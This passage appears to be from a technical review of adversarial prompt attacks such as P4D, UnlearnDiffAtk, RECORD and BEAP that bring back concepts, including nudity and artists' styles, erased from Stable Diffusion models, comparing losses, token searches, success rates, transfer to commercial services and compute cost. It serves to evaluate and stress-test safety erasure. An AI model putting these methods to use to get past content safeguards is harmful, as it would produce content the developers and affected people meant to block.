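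Averaging over many pictures brings the losses closer still. Imagine a large set of pictures that the unerased model made from the prompt P. Let m be the average of the true noise over all the ways in which such pictures could have produced a given z_t, and let f be the erased model's prediction. The usual decomposition of a squared error gives

E ‖ε − f‖² = E ‖ε − m‖² + E ‖m − f‖²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the candidate prompt. If the unerased denoiser predicted m perfectly, the second term would be P4D's loss, so the same prompt would minimize both losses. Beerens and colleagues likewise attribute the difference between the two losses mainly to the unerased model's imperfections, which P4D's loss encourages the erased model to reproduce.

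A search with one target image doesn't benefit from this averaging, so P4D's less noisy target should help most there, provided the unerased model has learned the concept well.

### Does the unerased model help?

Experiments conflict on whether UnlearnDiffAtk's loss works better than P4D's. Chin and colleagues tested a PEZ baseline that uses essentially the same loss as UnlearnDiffAtk. On ESD, it found working prompts only about half as often as P4D-N. The gap was much smaller on SLD-MAX, where the rates were 22.06 percent for PEZ and 25.67 percent for P4D-N with the safeguard on during P4D's search. Zhang and colleagues, however, report that UnlearnDiffAtk did better than P4D on nudity prompts for ESD, reaching 76.05 percent against 69.71 percent, a difference of nine prompts out of 142.

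That lead doesn't seem to be specific to one setting. Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of added tokens and their position. UnlearnDiffAtk was ahead at six of the seven lengths and tied at the other. It was also ahead in all four positions, though by only one prompt when the tokens came after the original prompt.

However, the set-ups differ in ways that could explain both results. The table compares Chin and colleagues' run of P4D-N on the nudity prompts for ESD with the two attacks in Zhang and colleagues' main test on that model.

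| | Chin and colleagues, P4D-N | Zhang and colleagues, both attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Discarded | Kept, after the new tokens |
| New tokens | 16 | 5 |
| Updates | 3,000 | 40 |
| Prompts that work without an attack | Excluded | Counted as successes (20.42%) |
| Success of random tokens | 0.95% | 57.75% |

The last row is probably the most important. Zhang and colleagues succeeded on 57.75 percent of prompts just by putting random tokens in front of the original prompt and allowing 40 attempts. P4D's loss raised this by 12 percentage points and UnlearnDiffAtk's by 18. Most of the successes therefore needed neither loss, and the original prompt presumably supplied much of the content. In Chin and colleagues' test, random tokens almost never worked, so nearly all the information had to come through the loss, and a less noisy target would matter more.

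The number of updates may matter too. Chin and colleagues gave P4D 3,000 updates rather than 40, and the loss that is better after 40 may not be better after 3,000. A search that stops at 40 would also end before P4D's first image check, which comes after 50. UnlearnDiffAtk also updates its tokens by a different method from P4D's, so even Zhang and colleagues' comparison is between two complete attacks rather than only their losses. Each group found that its own method performed better, which is common when researchers have tuned one method and adapted the other.

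In an independent comparison, Beerens and colleagues gave both attacks 64 tokens and no fixed original prompt. P4D did better on five of six models with Van Gogh's style erased and tied on the sixth. This fits the idea that the unerased model helps when there is no original prompt, but the attacks also used different search methods, which may have affected the results.

The appendix to their paper has a cleaner comparison, which uses both losses on soft prompts. They trained on 100 pictures from the unerased model, going through them 50 times in batches of 16, and changed only the target. With each loss, they made 500 soft prompts per erased model and generated one picture from each prompt. They then used Stable Diffusion 2.1 as a diffusion classifier to check whether each picture showed the concept. The table gives the success rates for ESD on all five concepts, followed by four of the larger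 differences on other models. SPM and ScissorHands are two more erasure methods.

| Erased concept | Erasure method | True noise | Unerased model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | ESD | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Nudity | ESD | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| Church | ESD | 95.6% | 100.0% |
| Garbage truck | ESD | 98.0% | 98.8% |
| Parachute | ESD | 91.2% | 99.4% |
| Van Gogh's style | UCE | 91.4% | 98.4% |
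| Church | ScissorHands | 22.8% | 64.6% |
| Garbage truck | ScissorHands | 18.0% | 3.8% |
| Parachute | SPM | 73.6% | 46.6% |

On ESD, the unerased model's prediction is as good or slightly better, with the clearest gain for parachutes. Elsewhere, the large differences go both ways. With ScissorHands, one loss works better for churches and the other for garbage trucks. Each rate comes from 500 pictures, so gaps this large are not sampling noise. Beerens and colleagues suggest that the unerased model's prediction helps a little when the classifier readily recognises that model's pictures of the concept, because the model's output is then more informative.

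Many of the rates are close to 100 percent, which leaves little room for one loss to beat the other. Soft prompts are also an easy case, and the averaging from training on 100 pictures should make the losses agree. Beerens and colleagues then used P4D's loss in RECORD, but they did not repeat the controlled comparison on hard prompts, where the search is more difficult and the choice of target might matter more.

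A search that uses a target image without the unerased model can bring erased concepts back at high rates. There is weaker evidence that this works better than using the unerased model, whose benefit seems to depend on the rest of the set-up. Chin and colleagues' conclusion that information from both models improves the attack holds for their own search, but Zhang and colleagues' results are a reason not to extend it to every search.

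### Where the target image comes from

Zhang and colleagues' main experiments still used the unerased model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, but only to generate the target images before the search. To find out whether this mattered, they attacked ESD again with target images from Stable Diffusion 2.1.

| Erased concept | Images from version 1.4 | Images from version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 76.05% | 73.94% |
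| Van Gogh's style, first guess | 32% | 34% |
| Van Gogh's style, first three guesses | 76% | 82% |
| Church | 60% | 60% |

The two rows for Van Gogh differ in whether his style had to be the detector's top prediction or only among its top three. For nudity, the results differ by only three prompts out of 142. For Van Gogh's style, they differ by one prompt out of 50 on the strict count and three on the lenient one, both in favour of version 2.1. The attack evidently doesn't depend on pictures from the model from which the erased one was derived.

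Stable Diffusion 2.1 is from the same family as 1.4, so its pictures may be easier for an erased version of 1.4 to denoise than a scanned painting or a photograph. Zhang and colleagues also tried pictures from the internet, which need not match the original prompt as long as they contain the erased concept. They describe the results as competitive but give only two examples, one for Van Gogh's style and one for nudity, and no success rate.

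## How gradients are turned into prompt tokens

The losses of P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk both give a gradient for every token embedding in the candidate prompt. The gradient shows in which direction to move an embedding, but an attacker who wants a hard prompt can only swap one token for another. P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk and RECORD turn gradients into tokens in different ways. RECORD uses P4D's loss but succeeds much more often than P4D, so how an attack searches for tokens seems to matter a great deal.

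### Why token choice has no gradient

A token is identified by its row number in the embedding table. The order of the rows is arbitrary, so the loss has no meaningful gradient with respect to that number. The loss does have a gradient with respect to the token's embedding, but a small step along that gradient almost always produces a vector that is not the embedding of any token.

CLIP's vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens allows roughly 10^75 prompts of 16 tokens, too many to try them all. The simplest shortcut is to optimise a soft prompt and then replace each of its vectors with the nearest token embedding. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain et al., 2023) cites earlier research on language models in which this rounding badly damaged well-trained soft prompts. Other methods round after every step but can get stuck.

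Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, with embeddings in the plane: "boat" at (0, 0), "swirl" at (4, 0) and "night" at (0, 3). The prompt contains "boat", where the gradient of the loss is (−1.5, 0.3). Moving against the gradient with a step size of 1 leads to (1.5, −0.3), which is 1.53 from "boat" and 2.52 from "swirl", so the nearest token is still "boat". If the program now rounds the vector back to (0, 0), it loses all its progress, and every later step on the same data will be identical. Wen and colleagues call such embeddings "stagnant" and note that avoiding the problem can take a lot of tuning.

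### P4D's soft prompt

P4D adopts PEZ, a method from Wen and colleagues that keeps a soft prompt throughout optimization and replaces it with discrete tokens only at the end. Each update has three steps.

1. The program finds the nearest token embedding for each vector in the soft prompt. These embeddings form the current hard prompt.
2. It computes the loss and the gradient at the hard prompt.
3. It applies this gradient to the soft prompt.

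With γ for the learning rate and Proj for the search for the nearest token, the update is

soft ← soft − γ ∇L(Proj(soft))

In the example, the soft prompt stays at (1.5, −0.3) after the first update. The hard prompt is still "boat", so the gradient is the same, and the second update moves the soft prompt to (3, −0.6). This point is 1.17 from "swirl" and 3.06 from "boat", so the token changes. Small steps can thus accumulate until the token changes, even when no single step is large enough to change it. If the noisy latent changes between updates, adding up the gradients also averages out some of their noise.

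Wen and colleagues took the idea from the training of neural networks whose weights can have only a few values, such as −1 and 1. There too, keeping a continuous copy of the weights worked better than rounding them after each step.

PEZ has no way of knowing whether the new token is better, however. It applies a gradient from one point to a different point, and the gradient describes the loss only near the old token. Suppose the loss at a point (x, y) is

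L = 0.75 (x − 1)² + 0.15 (y + 1)²

which has the gradient given above at "boat". The loss is then 0.90 for "boat", 3.15 for "night" and 6.90 for "swirl", so PEZ has just exchanged the best token for the worst. At "swirl" the gradient is (4.5, 0.3), which sends the soft prompt back to (−1.5, −0.9) and restores "boat". Three more updates bring back "swirl".

Because PEZ can wander like this, its last prompt may be a poor one. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024), which compares several methods for finding hard prompts, runs PEZ for 3,000 steps and returns the prompt with the highest CLIP similarity. P4D's image check serves a similar purpose but covers only one prompt in every 50.

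Chin and colleagues also kept Wen and colleagues' learning rate of 0.1, 3,000 updates and AdamW optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each number separately. But Wen and colleagues matched prompts to pictures with CLIP alone, so they didn't need to compute gradients through the diffusion model. P4D needs those gradients to attack ESD, because ESD edits the denoiser.

### What UnlearnDiffAtk projects

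Zhang and colleagues use projected gradient descent, which projects the result of each gradient step back to the permitted values. They run 40 updates with AdamW and a learning rate of 0.01. The projection follows *TextGrad* (2022), a gradient-driven attack on language-processing models. *TextGrad* leaves the insertion of new words to future work. UnlearnDiffAtk does add tokens to the prompt, but it first reserves three to five positions for them, so the search only has to choose which tokens to put there.

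Published accounts disagree about what the method projects. According to Zhang and colleagues, the projection maps token embeddings to discrete text, which sounds like PEZ. Beerens and colleagues describe a search over probability distributions, in which each position has a weight for every token in the vocabulary and the text encoder receives the weighted average of the embeddings. In this account, the projection keeps the weights on the probability simplex, so none is negative and they sum to one.

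In the three-token example, the second version would work as follows. With equal weights, the average embedding is (1.33, 1), and the gradient of the loss at that point is (0.5, 0.6). The derivative of the loss with respect to a token's weight is the dot product of its embedding with this gradient, which is 0 for "boat", 2.0 for "swirl" and 1.8 for "night". A step of size 0.1 lowers the weights of "swirl" and "night". The projection then adds the same amount to all three weights so that they sum to one, giving 0.46 for "boat", 0.26 for "swirl" and 0.28 for "night". After enough updates, the program picks a token for each position, for example the one with the largest weight.

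This search also has a rounding problem. The best mixture is three-quarters "boat" and one-quarter "swirl", with a loss of 0.15, but a hard prompt has to contain one or the other. The loss for "boat" alone is 0.90.

Beerens and colleagues are probably right about the method. They ran UnlearnDiffAtk themselves and started most positions from a uniform distribution, which would make little sense in a program that stores only embeddings. Zhang and colleagues' one-sentence description might refer to the final choice of tokens, but their paper doesn't give enough detail to be sure.

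The starting distribution may also have affected the comparison between the attacks. Beerens and colleagues put the target prompt in the first few of the 64 positions, because UnlearnDiffAtk otherwise achieved no significant performance. The other positions began as an average of the whole vocabulary, which is unlike any input the text encoder was trained on. Zhang and colleagues' set-up has at most five such positions, followed by an ordinary prompt, so searching over 64 positions may have been much harder.

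### RECORD's one-token changes

RECORD uses coordinate descent, changing one token at a time while keeping the others fixed. Beerens and colleagues start from 64 random tokens and go through all the positions 20 times, in a new random order each time.

1. It draws a fresh noisy latent.
2. It tries 64 random tokens in the position, computes the gradient with respect to the embedding for each, and averages the 64 gradients.
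3. It ranks the whole vocabulary by the dot product of each embedding with the average gradient and keeps a shortlist of 64 tokens.
4. It computes the actual loss for every token on the shortlist and picks the best.
5. It compares this token with the current one on a fixed reference set of noisy latents and makes the change only if the loss is lower.

Older methods such as AutoPrompt, which finds prompts for language models, rank the vocabulary by the gradient at the current token. A lower score means a lower predicted loss. In the three-token example, the two rankings are very different.

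| Token | Actual loss | Score from gradient at "boat" | Score from average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| boat | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| night | 3.15 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| swirl | 6.90 | −6.0 | 2.0 |

The gradient at "boat" predicts that switching to "swirl" would lower the loss by 6, to −5.1, which is impossible for a squared error. The average of the gradients at all three tokens ranks them correctly because the loss in this example is a simple quadratic. A real denoiser's loss is far less regular, and RECORD samples only 64 of about 49,000 tokens, so it uses the ranking only to choose which tokens to test. Even if "swirl" ranked first, RECORD would compute its actual loss and keep "boat".

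Beerens and colleagues' pseudocode appears to rank tokens with the wrong sign. It selects the tokens most closely aligned with the gradient, which points towards a higher loss, but a search that minimises the loss should select tokens that point the other way. This may be only a slip in the description. If the search did use this sign, the last two steps would still reject changes that raise the loss, but the shortlist would contain few that lower it.

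The token with the lowest loss out of 64 may do well only on the one noisy latent used for the test. Comparing it with the current token on a reference set of other latents, which stays fixed throughout the search, makes such a token less likely to end up in the prompt.

### What RECORD's convergence guarantee covers

Beerens and colleagues claim that RECORD is guaranteed to reach a coordinate-wise local minimum, a prompt that no single-token change can improve. They reason that every accepted change lowers the loss and that there are finitely many prompts.

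This reasoning proves only that the search eventually stops making changes, because the loss on the reference set can never rise and so the search never returns to a prompt it has left. It could still stop at a prompt that a single change would improve. On each visit to a position, RECORD tests only one token against the reference set. To be tested, a token must get onto the shortlist and then beat the others there on a different latent, which a useful token might never do.

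The argument also gives no useful limit on the time required, because there are roughly 10^300 prompts of 64 tokens. Beerens and colleagues stop after 20 passes, even if the prompt is still improving.

Even a true coordinate-wise minimum can be far from the best prompt. For example, a two-token prompt might have a loss of 0.5, where changing either token alone raises the loss to at least 0.6 but one particular change to both lowers it to 0.1. RECORD can't reach that better prompt because it would first have to accept a worse one. This could easily happen with a two-token name such as Van Gogh, where neither half helps much without the other. PEZ updates all positions at once and accepts worse prompts along the way, so it could in principle make the double change, but nothing reliably steers it there.

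Finally, the guarantee covers the loss only on a limited set of noisy latents, so the loss may still be high on other latents and the erased concept may not appear in the final image.

*ReLAPSe* (2026) uses reinforcement learning instead of token gradients. A language model writes candidate prompts, and the program measures how much each one improves the erased model's noise predictions compared with no prompt. Training then makes the language model more likely to write prompts like the successful ones. This requires only the loss for each prompt, so it doesn't matter that tokens are discrete.

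### A new prompt or additions to the old one

P4D-N replaces the original prompt with 16 new tokens. P4D-K inserts one new token after every three tokens of the original, so the number of new tokens grows with the prompt's length. If each word of "a harbour at night in the style of Van Gogh" is one token, P4D-K adds three.

On the nudity prompts for ESD, P4D-N succeeded for 50.65 percent of starting prompts and P4D-K for 47.19 percent. At least one of them succeeded for 66.58 percent, so both did for about 31 percent. Chin and colleagues conclude that the variants find diverse prompts. If the variants' successes were independent, however, at least one would have succeeded for about 74 percent. The actual overlap is larger than chance would produce, so some starting prompts are evidently harder for both.

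With French horns as the erased object, P4D-N did far better than P4D-K, at 62.62 percent compared with 29.50 percent, possibly because P4D-K has to keep the words that ESD trained the model to avoid. The French horn test started with a single prompt and 305 random seeds, from which Chin and colleagues filtered out unsuitable cases, so the result may not generalize to other prompts. P4D-K's prompts are easier to read, however, because they keep most of the original text.

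### Prompt length

Wen and colleagues found that extra tokens always reduced PEZ's loss but did not always produce better pictures. They concluded that long prompts overfit and that about 16 tokens worked best. Chin and colleagues used 16 as the default for P4D-N and compared it with 8 and 32 on the nudity prompts. The last column gives the share of starting prompts for which at least one length worked. For Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) and negative prompts, the search ran with the safeguard off.

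| Safeguard | 8 tokens | 16 tokens | 32 tokens | Any length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 54.85% | 50.65% | 59.00% | 77.91% |
| SLD-MAX | 35.29% | 40.98% | 38.24% | 66.34% |
| SLD-STRONG | 47.32% | 50.25% | 45.54% | 77.98% |
| Negative prompts | 36.84% | 27.93% | 34.45% | 60.01% |

The best prompt length varies by model. Sixteen-token prompts gave the lowest rate on ESD but the highest on both versions of SLD. Chin and colleagues suggest that complex scenes need longer prompts and recommend trying several lengths.

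Combining lengths finds more weaknesses, but the gain may come mostly from searching more than once. Each search starts from new random tokens, so three searches with 16 tokens would probably also succeed for more starting prompts than a single search. Without a comparison between combined lengths and repeated searches at one length, it isn't clear whether a developer should vary the length or repeat the search.

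Chin and colleagues also tried giving each new prompt the same length as the original, on the assumption that longer originals describe more complicated pictures. On ESD, the rate barely changed, at 50.97 percent compared with 50.65 percent for a fixed 16 tokens. It fell on the other three safeguards, most of all on SLD-STRONG, from 50.25 to 40.18 percent. These results count against the idea that complex scenes need longer prompts, and Chin and colleagues now point out that a long prompt doesn't necessarily produce a complex picture.

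UnlearnDiffAtk adds far fewer tokens, and the number seems to matter little. Zhang and colleagues tried seven lengths on ESD, and the success rate stayed between 71.13 and 76.05 percent, a difference of seven prompts out of 142. Five tokens, their standard setting for nudity, gave the highest rate. The rates show no clear trend with length, although Zhang and colleagues report that longer additions generally help until they become too hard to optimise.

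### Where the new tokens go

The position of UnlearnDiffAtk's tokens had a larger effect. Zhang and colleagues put them before, after or in the middle of the original prompt, or spread them through it at equal intervals.

| Position of new tokens | UnlearnDiffAtk | P4D |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prompt | 76.05% | 69.71% |
| Spread through it | 73.94% | 70.42% |
| In the middle | 68.31% | 63.38% |
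| After the prompt | 66.90% | 66.20% |

Both attacks did better when at least some of the new tokens came early. CLIP's text encoder may explain this, because each token's vector depends only on that token and those before it. A token at the front can therefore change the vectors for the whole prompt, including the words that describe the erased concept, while a token at the end can influence the picture only through its own vector and those of the end marker and padding that follow.

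UnlearnDiffAtk's results fit this explanation well, since its success rate falls as fewer original words follow the new tokens. P4D's results fit less well, because it did slightly better with the new tokens after the prompt than in the middle of it. That difference is only four prompts, so it may be due to chance.

### Typing the result

The tokens found by a search can change when they are written out as text and tokenized again. Suppose a search chooses the word pieces "sun" and "flower" without a space between them. Together they spell "sunflower", and if the vocabulary has a token for the whole word, the tokenizer will use that instead. The denoiser then receives different vectors from those used in the search. To show that a hard prompt works when someone types it, a test has to convert the tokens to text, run the tokenizer again and generate the image from the result.

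### Why P4D's soft prompts often did worse

Chin and colleagues also ran P4D without the projection, so that the search could use any vectors as embeddings. On the nudity prompts for ESD, these soft prompts did much worse than hard prompts, even though the soft search space contains every hard prompt's embeddings and infinitely many others.

| Target | Soft, new prompt | P4D-N | Soft, inserted tokens | P4D-K |
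|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, ESD | 13.32% | 50.65% | 27.68% | 47.19% |
| Nudity, SLD-MAX | 25.00% | 25.67% | 33.55% | 38.69% |
| Nudity, negative prompts | 20.13% | 25.44% | 21.79% | 20.36% |
| Cars, ESD | 33.73% | 40.42% | 41.54% | 34.87% |
| French horns, ESD | 25.02% | 62.62% | 30.14% | 29.50% |

Despite this result, soft prompts are no less capable than hard prompts. P4D-N found hard prompts that worked for about half of the nudity prompts on ESD, and the soft search could have returned the same vectors, but it either failed to find them or failed to select them. The soft search also wasn't always worse. With inserted tokens, it did slightly better than the hard search on negative prompts and French horns and clearly better on cars.

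Beerens and colleagues' soft-prompt attack with P4D's loss also succeeded against ESD for at least 98 percent of pictures, for each of the five erased concepts they tested. They ran the attack from many random starting points and concluded that almost any starting point has a working soft prompt nearby.

Beerens and colleagues' attack has more freedom than Chin and colleagues', however, because it optimises the text encoder's output rather than the token embeddings that go into the encoder. Some encoder outputs may be impossible to produce from any token embeddings, so the attack's success doesn't by itself prove that Chin and colleagues' soft search could have done equally well. The attack in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods* is closer to that search because it learned a single new word embedding, and it still brought back erased styles.

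The two soft attacks use a similar total number of noisy latents, but Chin and colleagues use them one at a time, all from the same picture, while Beerens and colleagues use batches from 100 pictures. The batched gradients should therefore be much less noisy, and a soft prompt trained on many pictures is less likely to fit the accidental details of one.

The learning rate could be another cause. Wen and colleagues chose 0.1 for a search that projects the soft prompt onto real token embeddings, so small movements of the soft prompt don't reach the model. Without the projection, every movement does. If Chin and colleagues kept the same rate for their soft search, it may have jumped past good solutions or drifted to vectors that the text encoder handles badly.

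The projection may even help by preventing overfitting. Wen and colleagues optimised eight-token soft and hard prompts against CLIP, then generated pictures from them with Stable Diffusion. On one collection of web images, average similarity to the original picture was 0.408 for soft prompts and 0.697 for PEZ's hard prompts, and soft prompts also scored lower on the other three collections. A soft prompt has more ways than a hard prompt to lower the loss without affecting the finished picture. P4D's loss at a single timestep is likewise only a rough guide to the finished picture.

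Comparing the final losses of Chin and colleagues' two searches would help distinguish between these explanations. If the soft prompts had the higher loss, the optimiser must have failed to find a lower loss that was available. If they had the lower loss but still produced the concept less often, the problem would be the loss or the image check that selects the final prompt.

A successful soft prompt is weaker evidence about what users can do than a successful hard prompt, because nobody can type it. For some erasure methods, it may not test the erasure at all. The text-encoder version of AdvUnlearn, for example, edits only the text encoder, so an attack that supplies its own encoder output bypasses the edit and uses the original denoiser. A hard prompt has to go through the edited encoder.

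## What access the attacks need and what they cost

P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk and RECORD all compute gradients through the erased model, so anyone who runs them needs its weights. Their other requirements differ.

| | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | RECORD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients through the erased denoiser and text encoder | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Predictions from an unerased model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Prompt from the tester | One that brings out the concept in the unerased model | One to which the search adds tokens | One that names the concept, for the unerased model |
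| Target images | One, which the unerased model makes from the prompt | One, from any source | Pictures of the concept |

The developer of an erased model has all of this. So does anyone who downloads a version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 edited with ESD, because the original is also public. If a company erased a concept before release and never published the original, someone who downloaded the erased model could run UnlearnDiffAtk with pictures from the web, but not P4D or RECORD as published. Users of a hosted service, who send prompts and receive pictures, can't run any of the three.

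An outside auditor may not have the unerased model, because the developer decides what to share. P4D uses that model only to make the target image and to predict the noise in noisy versions of it, so the developer could share the image and a set of recorded predictions instead. Chin and colleagues did not try this.

Reporting results separately for each level of access helps because access varies so much. *M-ErasureBench* does this for two kinds of input besides prompts, learned embeddings and latents recovered from existing pictures. It tests each with white-box access and with black-box access, where the attacker sees only what the model returns.

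### Why attack a model you could retrain?

P4D requires the unerased model, but anyone who has that model can use it to generate a Van Gogh and doesn't need a prompt that gets one out of the erased model. UnlearnDiffAtk doesn't require the unerased model, but it does require the erased model's weights, and anyone who has those can retrain them instead.

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, found that retraining can restore an erased concept without any pictures of it. They used ESD to erase Van Gogh's style from a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that had learned 50 painting styles, then fine-tuned the model on synthetic pictures in the other styles with the ordinary denoising loss. After ESD, a classifier recognised Van Gogh's style in none of the pictures made from prompts that asked for it. After the fine-tuning, it recognised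 the style in all of them if ESD had run for 1,000 steps, and in 91 percent if ESD had run for 5,000.

But the synthetic pictures came from the unerased model, which an attacker in this position might not have. Yuan and colleagues assume that an erased model could make equally good ones, which is doubtful for ESD because it impaired picture quality more than most of the other methods they tested. Retraining also sometimes fails, as Aladawi and colleagues found with Van Gogh's style in ESD-x models. With SalUn, another erasure method, Yuan and colleagues recovered the style in 78 percent of pictures after 1,000 erasure steps but only 9 percent after 5,000.

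Yuan and colleagues also criticise prompt attacks for requiring the attacker to know the erased concept and have pictures of it. Their own attack doesn't need this knowledge during training, although the attacker still has to know what to ask for afterwards. It needs far more data, however. They describe a dataset in which the other 49 styles account for 19,600 pictures, whereas UnlearnDiffAtk can work from one picture.

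Chin and colleagues concede that requiring both models is "somewhat restrictive", but argue that P4D is a debugging tool for developers, who normally have full information about their own models. They add that it doesn't matter whether anyone would ever type the prompts, because a model should not produce the content in any case. Zhang and colleagues compare their attack to worst-case tests of image classifiers, in which the tester gives the attacker every advantage to see whether the defence holds.

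This is a good reply if the claim under test is that no prompt can bring the concept back. One working prompt refutes that claim, however the tester found it. A failed search is much weaker evidence for it, since another search might succeed. For example, P4D found working prompts for many more of the ESD starting prompts when Chin and colleagues combined three prompt lengths.

Prompt attacks do not test whether retraining can restore an erased concept. A model could resist every prompt search and still relearn Van Gogh's style from a few thousand pictures. The attacks also cannot estimate how often ordinary users will see the erased concept, because they search for inputs that ordinary users would be unlikely to try. A hosted service may also filter prompts. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Exploitable*, point out that even simple filters can catch many adversarial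 prompts, because a language model gives such odd strings of words a very low probability.

The attacks still have some bearing on hosted services, because someone could search for a hard prompt on a downloaded model and then type it into a model they can't inspect. Chin and colleagues tested how well nudity prompts found by P4D-N transferred between safeguards. Of the prompts that worked on ESD, about 95 percent also got past SLD-MAX and 62 percent got past negative prompts, but only 18 percent of the prompts found on SLD-MAX worked on ESD. Transfer therefore depends heavily on the model used for the search, and an attacker would do well to choose one that is hard to break.

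Chin and colleagues also took P4D-K prompts that had worked on all four of their local safeguards and tried them on commercial services in 2024. The prompts worked 30.70 percent of the time on Midjourney and 8.77 percent on DALL·E 3, which refused some of them. These results are weak evidence about concept erasure, because it isn't clear that either service used it. Chin and colleagues give no rate for the original prompts on these services, so some of the successes may not have needed P4D.

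### Updates and GPU time

Researchers measure the computation these attacks need in gradient steps, generated pictures or GPU time. Chin and colleagues give enough detail to compare all three for P4D. A search makes 3,000 updates and generates 60 pictures for its image checks. Depending on the safeguard, it takes 20 to 30 minutes per prompt on two A5000 GPUs, or 40 to 60 GPU-minutes. Each update takes an average of 0.4 to 0.6 seconds of elapsed time, including the checks. The searches for the 361 nudity prompts in the ESD test would have taken 120 to 180 hours on the two GPUs.

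Zhang and colleagues timed UnlearnDiffAtk and their own run of P4D on a single A6000 GPU. The table gives average minutes per prompt.

| Erased target | UnlearnDiffAtk | P4D | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe concepts | 26.29 | 34.70 | 24.2% |
| Van Gogh's style | 38.87 | 50.79 | 23.5% |
| Objects | 31.32 | 43.65 | 28.2% |

The UnlearnDiffAtk paper attributes its time saving over P4D to not needing a second model, and a rough estimate supports this. Both attacks run forward and backward passes through the erased denoiser, and P4D also runs a forward pass through the unerased one. If a backward pass takes one to two times as long as a forward pass, leaving out the extra forward pass should save between a quarter and a third of the time. P4D could avoid much of this extra computation by using a fixed set of noisy latents, computing the unerased model's predictions once and reusing them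 in every update.

UnlearnDiffAtk's searches take about as long as Chin and colleagues' P4D searches, although UnlearnDiffAtk makes only 40 updates per search and P4D makes 3,000. For unsafe concepts, an UnlearnDiffAtk search takes 26.29 minutes, or 39 seconds per update, which is far longer than one gradient through Stable Diffusion should take. Zhang and colleagues sample 50 timesteps, so each update probably combines gradients from all 50. That would make 2,000 gradients per search, at about 0.8 seconds each, including any time spent generating pictures. If so, the two papers' searches differ much less in computation than in number of updates.

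At these speeds, testing one erased model on the 142 nudity prompts takes about 62 GPU-hours with UnlearnDiffAtk and 82 with P4D. Zhang and colleagues' complete test of unsafe concepts covered 1,625 prompts on each of three models. If every prompt needed a search, UnlearnDiffAtk alone would have taken about 2,100 GPU-hours. By comparison, Concept Ablation erases a concept in about five minutes. Even allowing for different hardware, a thorough test can take hundreds of times as long as the edit, which may tempt developers to test on only a few prompts.

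### RECORD's larger budget

RECORD needs far more gradients. Beerens and colleagues go through 64 token positions 20 times and average 64 gradients at each visit:

64 × 20 × 64 = 81,920 gradients

The search also computes the loss for 64 shortlisted tokens at each visit, which adds another 81,920 forward passes, not counting the comparisons on the reference set. At P4D's speed of 0.4 to 0.6 seconds per update, the gradients alone would take 9 to 14 hours. The real time was probably much shorter, because Beerens and colleagues used an H100, a much faster GPU, and a program can compute the 64 gradients for one position in parallel. They acknowledge that the method's heavy computation and need for white-box access are weaknesses.

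Beerens and colleagues gave RECORD, P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk 64 tokens each, but they didn't report the number of steps or running time for the last two. If P4D ran for its usual 3,000 updates, RECORD computed about 27 times as many gradients. RECORD's one-token changes may well be a better way to search, but we can't tell from this comparison how much of its large lead comes from them and how much from more computation.

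A fairer test would run P4D 27 times from different random tokens and keep the best prompt. Repeated searches would probably raise P4D's success rate but might not close the gap.

### Searching without the weights

Chin and colleagues compared P4D with Advprompt, a black-box method from 2023, using ten searches per target. P4D took 20 to 30 minutes per prompt, while Advprompt took three to five hours. P4D also succeeded more often on every target except negative prompts, where Advprompt succeeded in one more of the ten searches.

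Advprompt ran for 5,000 steps, so each step took about two to four seconds. A black-box search must generate a finished picture to evaluate a prompt, whereas P4D can compute a gradient from a single denoising step. Advprompt was also somewhat disadvantaged because its developers designed it for attackers who may use only some tokens, and Chin and colleagues had to adapt it to erased models.

Newer black-box attacks need far fewer pictures. BEAP, by Komaei Koma and colleagues, has a large language model write ten prompts in ordinary English. The erased model makes a picture from each, and separate programs score the pictures for the presence of the erased concept, match to the original prompt and visual quality. The language model then receives the scores of some of the better prompts and writes ten more. The search stops when a prompt passes the thresholds for all three scores or after ten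 rounds, so it uses at most 100 pictures.

On nudity prompts for erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, BEAP needed an average of 32.1 images per starting prompt, with each failed search counted as 100. The average would be lower if it included only successful searches. Komaei Koma and colleagues assume that the attacker knows which concept was erased and can send repeated prompts. They switched off the safety filters and did not model a service that slows down or blocks suspicious users, so 32 images may be too low an estimate for a well-defended service.

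In their tests, BEAP succeeded more often than UnlearnDiffAtk despite having no access to the weights. Gradients may still help, because BEAP can rewrite the whole prompt while UnlearnDiffAtk normally adds only a few tokens. But a developer who runs only white-box attacks could miss prompts that an outsider would find. The developer can run both kinds, and random tokens are worth trying first because they need no gradients and worked for more than half of Zhang and colleagues' nudity prompts on ESD.

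### Comparing pictures with gradients

BEAP's 32.1 pictures and P4D's 3,000 updates can be compared by converting both to forward passes of the denoiser. With 25 denoising steps per picture and two passes per step, BEAP needs about 1,600 passes. Each P4D update takes roughly as much computation as three or four passes, and the image checks add about 3,000 more. P4D therefore needs the equivalent of 12,000 to 15,000 passes, about eight times as many as BEAP.

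This comparison leaves out the scoring programs that BEAP also has to run and its language model, which is far larger than Stable Diffusion. It also leaves out memory. P4D needs more than ordinary picture generation does because it has to keep intermediate results for the backward pass. Someone attacking a hosted service is limited by the price per picture and the number of prompts the service will accept, so the denoiser's computation hardly matters.

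Finding a working prompt takes longer on average than running one search, because some searches fail. P4D-N succeeded for about half of the nudity prompts on ESD, so at 20 to 30 minutes per search, each success took about 40 to 60 minutes on two GPUs. On a model where only one search in ten succeeded, each success would take 200 to 300 minutes.

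## Success rates on erased models and how they are counted

Zhang and colleagues tested P4D on ESD models with Van Gogh's style erased and reported a success rate of 78 percent under a lenient rule for counting successes and 30 percent under a strict one. Beerens and colleagues got 6.6 percent in their own test. Much of the disagreement comes from how each group chose its prompts and counted its successes.

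### P4D's starting prompts

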